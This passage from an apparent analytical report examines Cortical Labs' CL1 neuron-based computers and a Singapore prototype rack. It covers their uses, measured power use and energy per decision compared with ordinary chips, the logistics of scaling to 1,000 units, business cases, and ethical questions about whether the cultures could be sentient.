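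The partners name four main uses: drug discovery, humanoid robotics, cybersecurity and fraud detection. Their prospects differ a great deal.

The neurons don't have to outperform a computer to be useful in drug discovery, because they are human tissue, which no graphics chip can replace. Researchers can grow them from the cells of a patient with a neurological disease, add a drug and measure how their activity changes. Min notes that such cultures may carry a donor's genetic traits, and Patani hopes they will shorten the path from a laboratory finding to a treatment. Differences between cultures still make it harder to isolate a drug's effect, but biologists already deal with this by testing many samples.

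The robot dog that Cortical Labs showed in October gives some support to robotics as an application. Chong told Information Age that robots and drones are a natural fit because they have to respond in real time to the physical world that people live in. But a factory robot needs to make reliable decisions within fractions of a second, and the cultures in the navigation study took several seconds to make each move and often made the wrong one.

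Cybersecurity and fraud detection are more speculative. Chong told Information Age in March that people had started to look at cybersecurity, but the CL1 experiments published so far concern games, navigation and handwritten digits. Fraud fits the idea of scarce data in one respect, since a new type of fraud begins with only a few known cases. But a bank must check huge numbers of payments and be able to explain why it blocked any one of them. It would also want the same payment to get the same answer each time, which is difficult with a culture that changes with each use.

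Bloomberg Law's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's story on the March announcements, described the technology as "years or decades away from challenging mainstream technology". Chong is more optimistic and, according to Landymore, told Bloomberg that CL1s will one day be faster than traditional computers. Kagan expects future systems to combine neurons and silicon. The computer scientist Steve Furber gave Live Science a reason for caution: scientists are still far from understanding how the brain processes and stores information. Without that understanding, Cortical Labs has to work out how best to stimulate and read its cultures largely by trial and error, as Zhou and colleagues did with their 1,296 settings.

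Bloomberg's judgment seems right for general computing, and perhaps optimistic, since "years" would require much faster progress than the step from Pong to the six-by-six grid. It applies less to laboratory uses. Karl Friston, who developed the theory behind the feedback in Pong, told IEEE Spectrum that the CL1's "real gift" is letting scientists experiment on "a little synthetic brain", rather than a contribution to computer science. Patani's group could use the 20 units that way now, whether or not they ever replace graphics chips for any task.

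## How much electricity the rack uses, and for how much work

The partners haven't published a measurement of the Singapore rack's power use, though they present it as a way to save electricity. The best evidence is an appendix to Zhou and colleagues' navigation study, which reports the power consumption of CL1s on the Cortical Cloud. These units draw little power, but they do so little work in the published experiments that each decision uses far more energy than it would on an ordinary computer.

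### About 23 watts per unit

Over two days, Zhou and colleagues collected 96,186 readings from 67 units, or about one reading per unit every two minutes.

| Share of readings at or below this level | Power in watts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10.6 |
| 10% | 18.0 |
| 50% | 22.7 |
| 90% | 23.8 |
| 99% | 25.5 |

At the median, the Singapore rack would use

20 × 22.7 = 454 watts

or about 4,000 kilowatt-hours in a year of continuous operation. Even if every unit drew 25.5 watts, the total would be only 510. Strictly, a total calls for the mean, which the appendix doesn't give. The low readings lie further from the median than the high ones, so the mean is probably a little lower, perhaps 21.5 watts, which would put the rack at 430.

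The readings come from units under "typical load" in the cloud service. Zhou and colleagues don't report busy and idle units separately, or break down the power use by heating, pumps, electronics and built-in computer. The Singapore units are the same model, so they should draw about as much power, though room temperature and pump use could make a small difference.

### Where the 1,000 watts come from

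Stan reported in August that, according to Cortical Labs, a unit uses about 25 watts and a full rack uses 800 to 1,000 watts. Entrepreneur Asia Pacific reported the same month that the Singapore rack has only 20 units, which would use 500 watts at 25 watts each, so the full-rack figure refers to a larger rack. *Cortical Labs launches CL1, the first biological computer* (Mitchell, 2025) and Cosmos both gave 850 to 1,000 watts for a rack of 30 units.

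The number of units explains most, but not all, of the conflict, because 30 units at 25 watts each would use only 750 watts.

| Basis | One unit | 20 units | 30 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured median | 22.7 W | 454 W | 681 W |
| Measured 99th percentile | 25.5 W | 510 W | 765 W |
| Company figure per unit, August 2026 | 25 W | 500 W | 750 W |
| Company figure for 20 units, April 2026 | 30 W | 600 W | 900 W |
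| Launch figure for 30 units, March 2025 | 28–33 W | 567–667 W | 850–1,000 W |

Each CL1 contains the system that keeps its neurons alive, and the measured power covers that system. IO+ writes that the figure for the full rack includes life support, which suggests that the 25 watts don't. The difference is more likely to exist because the launch figure was a cautious estimate, made before Cortical Labs had a rack online, since engineers who plan a power supply need a number that the equipment won't exceed. Shared equipment, such as a network switch, could also account for part of the difference.

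The April figure, which DataCentreNews UK attributes to Cortical Labs, is 0.6 kilowatts for exactly 20 units. That is about a third higher than the total calculated from the median, so the company has, if anything, overstated the rack's consumption. Data Center Dynamics mistakenly gave a far higher figure for one CL1, which would put the Singapore rack at 17 to 20 kilowatts.

### What the readings leave out

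A CL1 needs a cell laboratory to work, and the readings don't include the electricity that laboratory uses. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of computing with unconventional materials, concludes that the need for sterile conditions and a supply of nutrients offsets the low power use of living tissue.

Incubators probably add little to the rack's electricity use. If an incubator draws 100 watts and holds 40 chips, it would use 3.6 kilowatt-hours per culture over the 60 days of maturing, while a CL1 uses about 65 in four months of work. The rest of the laboratory could add more, because it needs filtered air and cold storage. A single ultracold freezer, which many cell laboratories have, can use as much electricity as the whole rack. The Singapore laboratory also does other research, so only part of its electricity use should be counted toward the rack.

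Nearly all the electricity the rack uses turns into heat, which the building has to remove. If cooling and power distribution take 0.3 watts for every watt of equipment, the total rises from 454 to 590 watts. In Singapore's tropical climate, the building's air conditioning would cool the room while the CL1s heat their cells to keep them at 37°C. DayOne plans to test electrical load and cooling only after the prototype moves to one of its commercial buildings.

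The readings also leave out the power used by users' own computers. Simple programs can run on the CL1 itself, but the navigation study needed a separate server to choose settings and send them to the units. In a system like the one for Doom, a graphics chip that trains the encoder and decoder can easily draw more power than the CL1.

### Does the brain's efficiency carry over?

The partners base their efficiency argument on the human brain, which Zhou and colleagues say runs on an estimated 10 to 20 watts. In March DayOne wrote that a biological data center uses "the natural efficiency of brain-like organoids", and NUS Medicine made the same argument in August.

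Talavera and Ulmann (2025) compare the brain with the American supercomputer Frontier in *Brain Organoid Computing*. Frontier performs about 1.35 billion billion floating-point operations per second (FLOPS) and needs 24.6 megawatts. Estimates for the brain range from a million billion to a billion billion FLOPS at 20 watts. On these estimates, the brain is between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times more energy-efficient.

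Such a wide range is a reason to be cautious about the estimates. A brain doesn't perform floating-point operations, and there is no agreed way to convert its activity into them. Zhou and colleagues cite the highest estimate for the brain, but also argue that FLOPS per watt is a poor measure of living networks. If they are right, that measure can't establish that the brain is more efficient.

Comparing finished tasks avoids this problem. Olin-Ammentorp, an engineer at Argonne National Laboratory, does this in *More than MACs* (2025). A person speaks about 200 words a minute. In that minute, a 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules (a joule is one watt for one second), or 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp estimates from public benchmarks that language models on Nvidia's data center chips used distinctly less. The comparison is rough because the brain does much else while a person talks. Olin-Ammentorp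 includes the energy for that other activity because a brain can't switch it off.

The chips get this result by serving many users at once. Moving a model's weights out of memory takes a lot of energy, and a batch of requests can share the cost. If m is the energy each request adds and k is the fixed cost of loading the weights, a batch of b requests uses

energy per word fragment ≈ (m × b + k) / b

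A request processed alone accounts for all of k, while each request in a batch of a hundred accounts for a hundredth of it. The brain still has advantages, since it needs no batches, holds far more information than any single AI chip and learns as it works. But it is no longer safe to assume that brains generally produce more per joule.

Even if it were, a CL1 is not a small brain. A culture of 200,000 neurons has about one 430,000th as many as a human brain. If it used the same power per neuron, it would need

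20 watts × 200,000 / 86 billion ≈ 0.00005 watts

The box around the cells uses nearly 500,000 times as much energy as they do. In March, Tom's Hardware wrote in a headline that the computer "reportedly uses less energy than a calculator". That could be true of the cells alone but is certainly wrong for the unit. A brain also needs a body to keep it alive, but the whole human body uses about 100 watts, only five times what the brain uses.

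If each cultured neuron did as much work as a neuron in a brain, which is a generous assumption, the estimates that Talavera and Ulmann cite would give the culture between 2.3 billion and 2.3 trillion FLOPS. At 22.7 watts, its efficiency would be between 1/540 of Frontier's and about twice Frontier's. Even on the highest estimate, the millionfold advantage nearly disappears once the box's power use is included.

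The CL1 also does poorly on neurons per watt, a measure that seems to favor living cells. *Temporal-adaptive Weight Quantization for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) gives figures for the brain and for three chips whose circuits imitate neurons and their spikes.

| System | Neurons per watt |
|---|---|
| Human brain | 4.3 billion |
| TrueNorth chip | 15 million |
| Loihi 2 chip | 1 million |
| Tianjic chip | 42,000 |
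| CL1 with 800,000 neurons | 35,000 |
| CL1 with 200,000 neurons | 8,800 |

The table shows that the CL1, as a whole machine, is far less energy-efficient than the brain. It doesn't rank the systems by usefulness, because a living neuron is far more complicated than an artificial one on a chip, and the chips' figures may not include all the equipment around them.

### What one decision costs

Low power saves energy only if the work doesn't take correspondingly longer, because energy is power multiplied by time. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) reports that the Loihi 2 chip simulated a roundworm's nervous system with much less energy than a conventional program on a small Nvidia computer. Most of the saving came from finishing sooner, and the difference in power was modest. The CL1, by contrast, uses little power but involves long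 waits.

Neither the navigation study nor the Dresden study reports the energy used per decision. The estimates below multiply the median power by the published durations and assume that the units in both studies drew about as much power as the 67 that Zhou and colleagues measured.

With the best navigation settings, each move took 6 or 12 seconds, two-thirds of which was feedback:

6 × 22.7 ≈ 136 joules

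12 × 22.7 ≈ 272 joules

These figures include both right and wrong moves. Even in the last episode of the best 1% of runs, only 53% of moves matched the sensor reading, so electricity use was at least 258 joules per matching move.

In the digit experiment, Schottlender and colleagues needed about three hours for 1,000 images, or 10.8 seconds each:

10.8 × 22.7 ≈ 245 joules

The culture then rested for another three hours. If the unit stayed on at the same power to keep the cells alive, it used about 490 joules per digit, compared with 245 joules when the rest isn't counted. A language model that uses less than 6 joules per word could produce more than 40 words with 245 joules.

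Finding good settings also used electricity. If the navigation study's 4,000 hours count each unit's time separately, the CL1s used about 91 kilowatt-hours.

### The same tasks on an ordinary chip

The DQN in the navigation study was tiny, with one hidden layer of eight artificial neurons. If its only input was the sensor reading, choosing among three moves took

1 × 8 + 8 × 3 = 32 multiplications

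*Learning Neuron Dynamics within Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) assumes that one multiplication and addition on an old 45-nanometer chip uses 4.6 trillionths of a joule. The 32 multiplications would then need about 0.15 billionths of a joule, nearly a trillion times less than the culture uses for its move. Learning from the move takes several times as many calculations, which hardly affects the comparison.

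That comparison unfairly favors the chip because it counts only arithmetic, while the CL1 figure covers a whole machine. A whole laptop is a fairer comparison. Suppose it draws 30 watts and either makes 1,000 moves a second, including learning and running the simulated world, or classifies 10,000 small digit images a second with a linear classifier. Both speeds are modest for programs of this size.

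| Task | CL1 | Arithmetic only | Whole laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One navigation move | 136–272 J | 0.15 billionths of a joule | 0.03 J |
| One digit | 245 J | 0.07 billionths of a joule | 0.003 J |

The laptop uses about 4,500 times less energy per move than the CL1 at its faster setting, and about 80,000 times less per digit. These ratios depend on the assumed speeds, but a laptop ten times slower would still use far less energy than the CL1.

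The cultures learned from fewer moves than the DQN, so an energy comparison should also include the DQN's extra practice. Five episodes on a CL1, with the two-minute rests between them, take at least 23 minutes and use about 31,000 joules. The DQN needed at least four times as many episodes to reach the same score. Twenty episodes, or 600 moves, would use 18 joules on the laptop, and even the longest DQN runs, at 1,000 episodes, would use only about 900.

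Even if a robot needed only one move every six seconds, rather than a thousand a second, and its computer drew power while it waited, the computer would use less energy than the culture. A small single-board computer that runs continuously on 5 watts is more than enough for a network of this size, and it would use 30 joules per move, compared with the culture's 136. The CL1 also contains a conventional computer, which could almost certainly run the DQN while it waited for the neurons.

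### Comparisons with graphics chips and AI racks

Most coverage compares power use but not the work done. Capital Brief compares a CL1's 30 watts with the "up to 6,000 watts typically used by a GPU" (graphics chip). That figure fits a server with several GPUs better than a single one, since Olin-Ammentorp puts an Nvidia H100 at hundreds of watts. Cosmos compares the power of a 30-unit rack with the energy it took to train GPT-3, an early large language model, which was roughly 1,300 megawatt-hours. Power is the rate at which energy is used, so the two can't be compared directly. The same energy would run the Singapore rack for more than 300 years, but that would not produce a language model.

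The Singapore rack does use much less power than conventional racks. Stan gives several kilowatts for an ordinary server rack and more than 100 kilowatts for a dense AI rack, which is at least 220 times as much as the Singapore rack uses. The same 100 kilowatts would run about 4,400 CL1s. At the faster navigation setting, they would together make about 730 moves a second, fewer than the single laptop in the example above.

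The experiments so far were designed to study learning, with no attempt to save energy, so they don't show that an AI rack is the better tool for every job. But given their results, the CL1 rack's low power use isn't evidence that it can "scale AI capacity" with less electricity. Live Science also calls the company's efficiency claims speculative.

### The developers' replies

Zhou and colleagues reject operations per watt as a measure because living networks work through analog, partly random and biochemical processes instead of separate arithmetic steps, and because neuroscientists don't yet know exactly how those processes compute. The group expects fair energy benchmarks to become possible as that knowledge improves.

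They are right about FLOPS, but researchers can measure energy per completed task without a theory of how neurons compute. They could already plug a CL1 and an ordinary computer into power meters, give both the same task and compare the joules each needs to reach the same score. The total should include energy used during the culture's rest periods and failed runs, and the ordinary computer should run the simplest program that does the job. If the CL1 needed fewer joules per correct answer, that would support the efficiency claim.

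The paper's appendix makes a different comparison, with graphics workstations that use 579 to 641 watts on average. This comparison has the same weakness as those in the press, because nobody needs such a workstation to run a network with eight hidden neurons.

A better defense of the CL1 is that most of its power is fixed overhead. The cells use almost no power, and 80% of the readings lie between 18.0 and 23.8 watts, which suggests that consumption changes little with the workload. If so, the joules per move are high because the unit supports one small culture doing one slow task, and they would fall if it did more work.

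Cortical Labs could test the first part by measuring the power a single CL1 draws while it runs a task, while its culture rests, and with nutrient fluid in place of cells. Nearly equal readings would confirm that the power goes into support. The second part is harder to test, because the company would have to add cells, electrodes or cultures and show that useful output grows much faster than power use. To match the laptop's 0.03 joules per move, a CL1 would have to make about 4,500 times as many moves on the same power. If feedback were left out once a culture had learned the task, the CL1 would make moves three times as fast, at about 45 joules each, but the navigation study didn't test whether a culture keeps its skill without feedback. *Beyond Silicon* notes that the number of electrodes limits how much information can get in and out, so adding neurons alone might not help much.

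The most promising reply is Cortical Labs' claim, on its *Cortical Cloud* page, that real neurons learn "with minimal training and a fraction of the energy". Collecting data can take a lot of energy, so a learner that needs less data could save energy there, even if it uses a lot to make each decision.

Some evidence supports this. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that 25 years of human life take about as much energy as training a language model with 10 billion weights, and considers learning one of the main areas in which biology is still ahead. But Olin-Ammentorp's proposed remedy is better chips that borrow ideas from biology, and evidence from whole people is a poor guide to a culture on 59 electrodes. Talavera and Ulmann cite an experiment in which brain organoids reached similar accuracy to a standard program after 4 rounds of training, while the program needed 50 rounds to overtake them. But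 energy use can't be worked out from the number of rounds, because a round can take very different amounts of time on tissue and on a chip.

The navigation study allows a rough estimate of when the saving would be worth it. The DQN needed at least 450 more moves than the cultures, and the cultures' training cost about 31,000 joules. If the DQN needed no more than that, the culture would come out ahead when each extra move cost more than

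31,000 / 450 ≈ 70 joules

In a computer simulation, a move uses a tiny fraction of that energy, so the culture uses more energy than it saves. A real robot that draws 100 watts and takes ten seconds to try a move uses 1,000 joules each time. Avoiding 450 such attempts would save 450,000 joules, more than 14 times the energy used to train the culture.

This is the best case for the CL1's energy efficiency, but it depends on three conditions that nobody has yet tested together. Simulation must be inadequate for the task, so that the robot has to practice in the real world. The culture must need fewer attempts than the most data-efficient program available, which is not a standard DQN. The training must also stay useful for long enough, because the CL1 keeps using 22.7 watts afterward and would use up the 450,000 joules in five and a half hours. One trained program, by contrast, could run on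 a thousand robots without any of them having to learn the task again.

A test of this claim would therefore have to measure all the energy needed to train a robot and then operate it for several months. The total would include the energy used to search for good stimulation settings, move the robot and train replacement cultures. If it were lower than the total for the best conventional program, Cortical Labs would have shown that learning from less data saves electricity, even when each decision uses more than a hundred joules.

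## The plan for 1,000 units and what it would take

In March, DayOne described a validation phase at the university, followed by a move into one of its commercial data centers in Singapore, where engineers would test the CL1s with standard power distribution and cooling under "real-world load conditions". The partners were also exploring a phased expansion beyond the 20-unit rack that "could potentially reach up to 1,000 units", subject to technical validation and regulatory approvals.

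The expansion to 1,000 units is a possibility, not a commitment. DayOne gave no date or budget and did not say what score the CL1s would need to pass validation. In August, *Singapore unveils first biological data centre prototype* (Tarre, 2026) repeated the plan with the same conditions. NUS Medicine's own announcement that day omitted the figure of 1,000 and mentioned only an ambition to build a "large-scale" center.

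As of early December 2026, the partners don't appear to have announced a move, an order for more units or the end of the validation phase. On 18 October, Nexithon Technologies still described a single rack of 20 units.

Supplying 1,000 machines looks feasible, though supplying the cells would be harder. Gobi Partners (2026), a venture capital firm that invested in Cortical Labs, reported in March that the company had set up an engineering and manufacturing hub in Malaysia and planned to design its own chips. At the price in TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*, 1,000 units would cost $35 million, or $20 million at the lower price for full racks. They would need 34 racks of 30 units and draw about 23 kilowatts, roughly 0.1% of the 20-megawatt capacity of DayOne's building.

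### Two thousand cultures a year

The partners haven't published a plan for supplying that many units with neurons, so the estimates below are this report's own. They combine the CL1's advertised six-month culture life with the 60 days that Zhou and colleagues allowed for maturing.

If every culture works for six months, each unit needs two a year:

1,000 × 2 = 2,000 cultures a year

2,000 / 365 ≈ 5.5 cultures a day

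The number maturing at any time is the daily rate multiplied by the time each culture takes:

5.5 × 60 ≈ 330 cultures

At 200,000 neurons each, 2,000 cultures a year would need 400 million neurons. That is a modest number for a stem cell laboratory, since stem cells multiply and a single large flask can hold tens of millions. Technicians can also freeze young neurons, so they could make a year's supply in a few big batches. Most of the work comes afterward, when they have to coat each chip, place the cells on it, feed them for two months and check that they fire.

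Some cultures will never be usable. The failure rate is unknown, so the last two columns assume that one culture in five fails and that nobody can tell which until the 60 days are over.

| Working life of a culture | New cultures a day | Maturing at any time | New cultures a day, one in five failing | Maturing, one in five failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8.2 | 493 | 10.3 | 616 |
| 6 months | 5.5 | 329 | 6.8 | 411 |
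| 500 days | 2.0 | 120 | 2.5 | 150 |

The four-month row applies if the advertised six months include the time the culture takes to mature. The 500-day row uses the longest survival Chong has reported, though a culture still alive after 500 days may no longer be very useful.

A culture can fail because too few neurons survive thawing, because the cells clump together and come off the electrodes, or because the network stays nearly silent. Microbes can also get in whenever someone opens a culture to change its fluid. If this happened once in 10,000 changes (an invented rate), a culture that got fresh fluid every day would have about a 2% risk of contamination over six months. A researcher with a few cultures might never see it happen, but an operator with 1,000 would make 7,000 changes a week and lose a culture about every ten days.

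Losses on that scale are tolerable because each culture has its own unit and its own fluid. But a contaminated bottle of nutrient fluid or a bad batch of frozen neurons could ruin dozens of cultures before anyone noticed. Replacing them would take two months unless the operator kept spares, and spares would add to the 330.

The work also requires trained people. If technicians fed all 1,000 working cultures by hand every day and the 330 maturing ones three times a week, they would make about 8,000 fluid changes a week. At two minutes each, that is 266 hours, or nearly seven full-time jobs for feeding alone. The CL1's built-in pump could remove most of this work. But Zhou and colleagues fed most of their cultures by hand, so the validation phase should measure the pump's reliability over months in a large installation.

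If the data center moved away from the university's cell laboratory, someone would have to carry five or six living chips across the city each day, keeping them warm and sterile, or DayOne would have to build a second laboratory at the new site. The operator would also have to guess two months ahead which types of neuron customers will want.

### A thousand small computers

A thousand CL1s would hold about 200 million neurons, roughly as many as a rat's brain. Fibers connect the rat's neurons into one network, but a signal between two CL1 cultures has to leave the first through a few dozen electrodes, pass through conventional software and enter the second through a few dozen more.

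Graphics chips can work together because their contents are easy to copy. To train a model on 1,000 of them, developers copy the same weights to every chip and give each one a different share of the data. Each chip calculates how its share would change the weights. Software averages the 1,000 results and sends the same update back to every chip, so the update to every copy of the model reflects all the data.

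No software can read or set the synapses in a culture, so nobody can copy what one culture has learned to another. Each of a thousand cultures would have to learn the same task from scratch, with different wiring that drifts in its own way.

Many units can run many experiments at once. Cortical Labs already lets customers send a program to a whole array of CL1s through the Cortical Cloud. Running the same test on several units, as Zhou and colleagues did, also gives a more reliable score. If the navigation study's 4,000 hours count each unit's time separately, 1,000 units could do the same amount of work in four hours, as long as no experiment had to wait for the result of another. That would be a real gain for research, but each culture would still be steering one agent around a six-by-six grid.

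Software can also combine several cultures' responses to the same input. Liu and colleagues did this with three organoids and identified Braille letters more accurately than with one. Together, the three also handled artificial noise better than a single organoid did, and better than a classifier that read the stimulation pattern directly, without any tissue. Some of this improvement probably comes from redundancy, since the same letter went through all three organoids, which exchanged no signals with one another.

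Voting shows how far this approach could go. Imagine that 1,000 cultures answer the same yes-or-no question, that each is right 53% of the time, and that their errors are independent. On average, 530 give the right answer, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.53 × 0.47) ≈ 16

The majority is wrong only if the number of correct votes falls nearly two standard deviations below average, so the vote is right about 97% of the time. That is much better than 53%, but the question is no harder and answering it takes 1,000 times as much energy. If the encoder causes the same errors in all the cultures, extra votes help much less because the errors are no longer independent.

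To solve a bigger problem, the cultures would have to work on different parts of it and pass on their results. Cortical Labs is attempting this with HIVE, the 15 linked CL1s it presented in October, but the only evidence so far is press reports about early experiments. A convincing study would compare the linked units with the same 15 working separately. It would also run the linking software on recorded spikes to measure how much of any gain comes from the software.

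Measuring progress toward a larger computer is difficult. Schottlender and colleagues write in their survey that the lack of well-defined interfaces, coding schemes and benchmarks still fundamentally limits the field. Without an agreed benchmark, the partners could install 1,000 units and have no accepted way to show that those units can do anything 20 can't, except run more experiments.

### Who would pay first?

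Researchers already pay for access to CL1s, and Schottlender and colleagues note that many teams can't maintain the laboratory that living neurons need. At $300 a week, 1,000 units would bring in $15.6 million a year if customers rented every unit year-round. That would cover the purchase price in 1 to 2.25 years, not counting the cost of cells, staff and the building. But it would take more than eight times as many rentals as the Melbourne site can handle, and Cortical Labs hasn't said how busy that site is.

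A CL1 uses about 200 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, which would cost $40 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, while a year's rent is $15,600. Customers at that price are paying for access to living neurons, so low power use is not much of a selling point.

Drug testing has the best commercial case because the customer specifically wants human neurons. Cortical Labs' *Introducing the CL1* advertises the machine as an alternative to animal testing and says users can run ready-made tests from its touchscreen. Gobi Partners reports that academic and commercial institutions already use CL1s for work including drug discovery and disease modeling. The six seconds a culture takes to make a move wouldn't matter to a drug company, which could save a lot of money by finding out early that a compound disrupts human neurons.

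The CL1 competes with existing laboratory electrode plates, which hold dozens of small cultures and can test many compounds at once. Each CL1 holds only one culture, so it has to offer something the plates lack. It could measure whether a drug changes how well a culture learns a task, not only how often the cells fire. That requires a learning effect large and repeatable enough for a drug to change it visibly, which the navigation study doesn't yet show.

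Drug testing would also require many more cultures, because one that has received a drug may be useless for the next test. If each culture were used for one week-long test, 1,000 units would need 52,000 cultures a year, or about 142 a day, with more than 8,500 maturing at any time. With five doses of each drug and six cultures per dose, the units could test 33 drugs a week.

Someone would also have to add the drug to each unit, so the machines belong in a laboratory. Drug testing is the use most likely to make money, but it therefore gives DayOne little reason to put 1,000 units in a commercial data center. The 20 units near Patani's group are in a better location for it.

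Fraud detection is a much weaker case. Whether it uses neurons or software, a bank wants to catch more fraud without blocking more honest customers, and it already has programs for this. The Dresden group's best result was 95.6% accuracy in telling zeros from ones. Suppose a culture classified both honest and fraudulent payments with that accuracy, and one payment in 1,000 was fraudulent. Among 100,000 payments, it would catch 96 of the 100 frauds and flag about 4,400 honest payments, or 46 false alarms for every fraud it caught. A program with that accuracy would do just as badly, but banks can use more accurate ones.

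The cultures would also be too slow for a large card network, which handles thousands of payments a second. At six seconds per decision, 1,000 cultures could check about 167 payments a second if each worked on a different payment.

Chong presents the CL1 as a supplement to AI, while Thomas Tsao, chair of Gobi Partners, says Cortical Labs' systems are meant "to compete with silicon-based AI" in tasks that need continuous learning, such as robotics and cybersecurity. Chong's position is easier to defend because a supplement needs to be better at only a few things.

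Robotics could be one of them, but probably not soon. Kagan told Nield that robots still struggle to learn quickly or adapt when conditions change. That is a weakness, but a customer would still want proof that a culture handles such changes better than the best software. Nield suggests that neuron-controlled robots could one day work in remote or hazardous places. Such a robot would either have to carry a culture, which technicians couldn't reach to feed, or depend on a connection to one in a data center.

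### Two other ways to make money from neurons

FinalSpark, the Swiss company whose organoids Liu and colleagues used, rents out living tissue on a much smaller scale. Its platform, as Liu and colleagues describe it, has four electrode arrays, each holding four organoids about half a millimeter across. An organoid stays active for up to about 100 days under favorable conditions. Keeping all 16 places filled takes about 58 organoids a year, or roughly one a week, while 1,000 CL1s would need five or six cultures a day. A service for researchers can work at that size because its customers are buying access to tissue and don't need a powerful computer.

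FinalSpark's efficiency claims are much bolder. According to Stan, the company says its processors use around a million times less energy than digital chips. On its website, FinalSpark (2023) compares the human brain's 20 watts with an estimate by Kwabena Boahen of Stanford University that silicon would need 10 megawatts to match it, a ratio of 500,000. Like the Singapore partners' argument, that comparison is about a whole brain, not about 16 organoids with their pumps and electronics. FinalSpark also calls scaling up biocomputers "straightforward", but the evidence better supports its admission on the same page that creating large networks "is challenging".

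The Biological Computing Company, an American startup, studies how neurons in a dish process information, turns its findings into algorithms, and adds these to ordinary AI models, so its customers don't have to use living neurons. On 22 September 2026, *The Biological Computing Co. teams up with AWS* (Takahashi, 2026) reported that the company had partnered with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, to use the algorithms in everyday data center computing. Its first target is video generation with open-source models. The company claims its software makes this five times faster, and also cheaper, without reducing quality.

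This approach avoids nearly all the obstacles to the Singapore plan. The neurons stay in the company's laboratory, and a few dishes may be enough. The product is software, so Amazon can copy it to any number of servers. If a graphics chip produces a video in a fifth of the time while drawing the same power, it uses a fifth of the energy. The saving applies to work that data centers already do.

It is harder to know how much the neurons contribute. Engineers can also speed up video models without biology, such as by training them to produce a clip in fewer steps. A fair test would compare The Biological Computing Company's software with the best conventional method on the same model and hardware, at the same video quality. Customers may not care about the answer, because they can time how long the videos take to generate and judge their quality themselves.

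## Moral status, donor consent and the rules that apply

A data center with 1,000 CL1s could use up about 2,000 cultures of human neurons a year. If the cultures feel nothing, the main moral questions are about the people who donated the cells. If a culture can suffer, it also has what philosophers call moral status, meaning that it matters for its own sake.

### Could a culture feel anything?

In November 2024, scientists, ethicists and legal scholars met at the National University of Singapore to discuss brain organoids. *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* (Ishida, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) reports what they agreed on. The group defines sentience as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, a stricter definition than the one behind the dispute over the Pong paper's title. Most people in this debate accept that a sentient being has some moral status. The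 group thinks today's organoids are very likely too simple to be sentient, because they resemble at most parts of an early prenatal brain and lack the structure and connections of an adult one.

A CL1 culture has even less of a brain's architecture. It is a thin layer of cells whose connections follow no overall plan. It has no separate regions for sensing, evaluating and deciding, and no body whose needs it must meet.

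The small number of neurons in a CL1 culture is a weaker argument against sentience than the way they are organized. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, fewer than the 200,000 in a mixed CL1 culture at seeding, and a honeybee has about a million. Ishida and colleagues name bees as plausible candidates for sentience. But an insect's neurons form specialized circuits that combine its senses, steer its body and track its needs, and a culture has nothing comparable.

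The bioethicist Insoo Hyun and colleagues, whom Ishida and colleagues cite, argue that experience also requires complex interaction with an environment, which an organoid in a dish lacks. This applies less well to a CL1, which is built to give neurons an environment. So far that environment has been very simple, with three sensor readings and three moves in the navigation study. If Hyun and colleagues are right, this reason for doubting that the cultures have experience will get weaker as Cortical Labs gives them richer tasks.

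Others, including the philosophers Jonathan Birch and Heather Browning, argue that neural tissue might need protection once its organization could plausibly support sentience, even if nobody can prove that it does. A common objection to conscious AI, that silicon chips aren't alive, doesn't apply to a CL1 culture because it consists of living human neurons. Cultures also seem to adapt their behavior. Ishida and colleagues write that a system like the one that played Pong appears to show goal-directed activity, though the moral importance of such activity is controversial.

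There is no agreed test for consciousness, and leading theories differ widely on whether lab-grown tissue could have it. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly a system's parts affect one another as a whole, so a densely connected culture might have a little of it. Global workspace theory ties it to the sharing of information among many specialized processes, which a culture doesn't seem to have.

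The case against sentience in present cultures is much stronger than the case for it. Adaptive behavior is weak evidence of sentience, since a program with eight artificial neurons also learned the navigation task, and hardly anyone thinks it felt anything. But the cultures could become more complex, and Ishida and colleagues recommend preparing for that. They favor proportionality, which means the closer tissue comes to sentience, the better the reason for using it must be. Researchers would have to show that their aim is important and that no less troubling method would achieve it. The group would not restrict work on tissue without plausible signs of sentience.

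Ishida and colleagues also warn that a ban on organoid research could cause more suffering than it prevents, because scientists might use animals instead. This is a good argument for testing drugs on a CL1, which could spare mice, but not for using one to detect fraud, where the alternative is ordinary software. If cultures ever became plausible candidates for sentience, it could be justifiable to use a CL1 for drug testing but not for a bank's fraud detection.

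### Is random feedback unpleasant?

After a wrong move, a culture in the navigation study received random pulses, which can look like punishment. Zhou and colleagues call this feedback "plasticity inducing", meaning it is meant to loosen the connections that produced the move. They describe good outcomes as favorable "from the perspective of the designer". "Wrong" is therefore the engineers' judgment, and nothing indicates that the culture shares it.

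The random pulses had the same current and width as the orderly ones, and there weren't always more of them. The orderly bursts, each 80 milliseconds long, added up to 40 pulses per electrode. At the faster of the best settings, the random signal lasted four seconds, with gaps corresponding to 3 to 25 pulses a second, and on average a third of the electrodes took part. Even at the highest rate throughout, the average would be

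25 × 4 × 1/3 ≈ 33 pulses per electrode

At the slower setting, the signal lasted twice as long and the maximum was 67. In the Pong experiment, the signal was clearly stronger after a miss than after a hit.

But stronger stimulation isn't necessarily painful. Pain from an injury normally starts in specialized nerve endings. Brain tissue lacks these, which is why surgeons can operate on the brains of awake patients. Ishida and colleagues warn against confusing a response to a harmful stimulus with the experience of pain. A culture of cortex cells has neither the nerve endings nor the circuits that make a signal unpleasant.

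The Pong results make it hard to believe that unpredictability is itself bad for a network that tends to avoid it, which is how someone who accepts the free energy principle might reply. The neurons' own activity was less predictable at rest than during play, and silence after a miss disrupted that activity more than random pulses did. If unpredictable activity meant suffering, a culture would suffer more at rest than while playing Pong.

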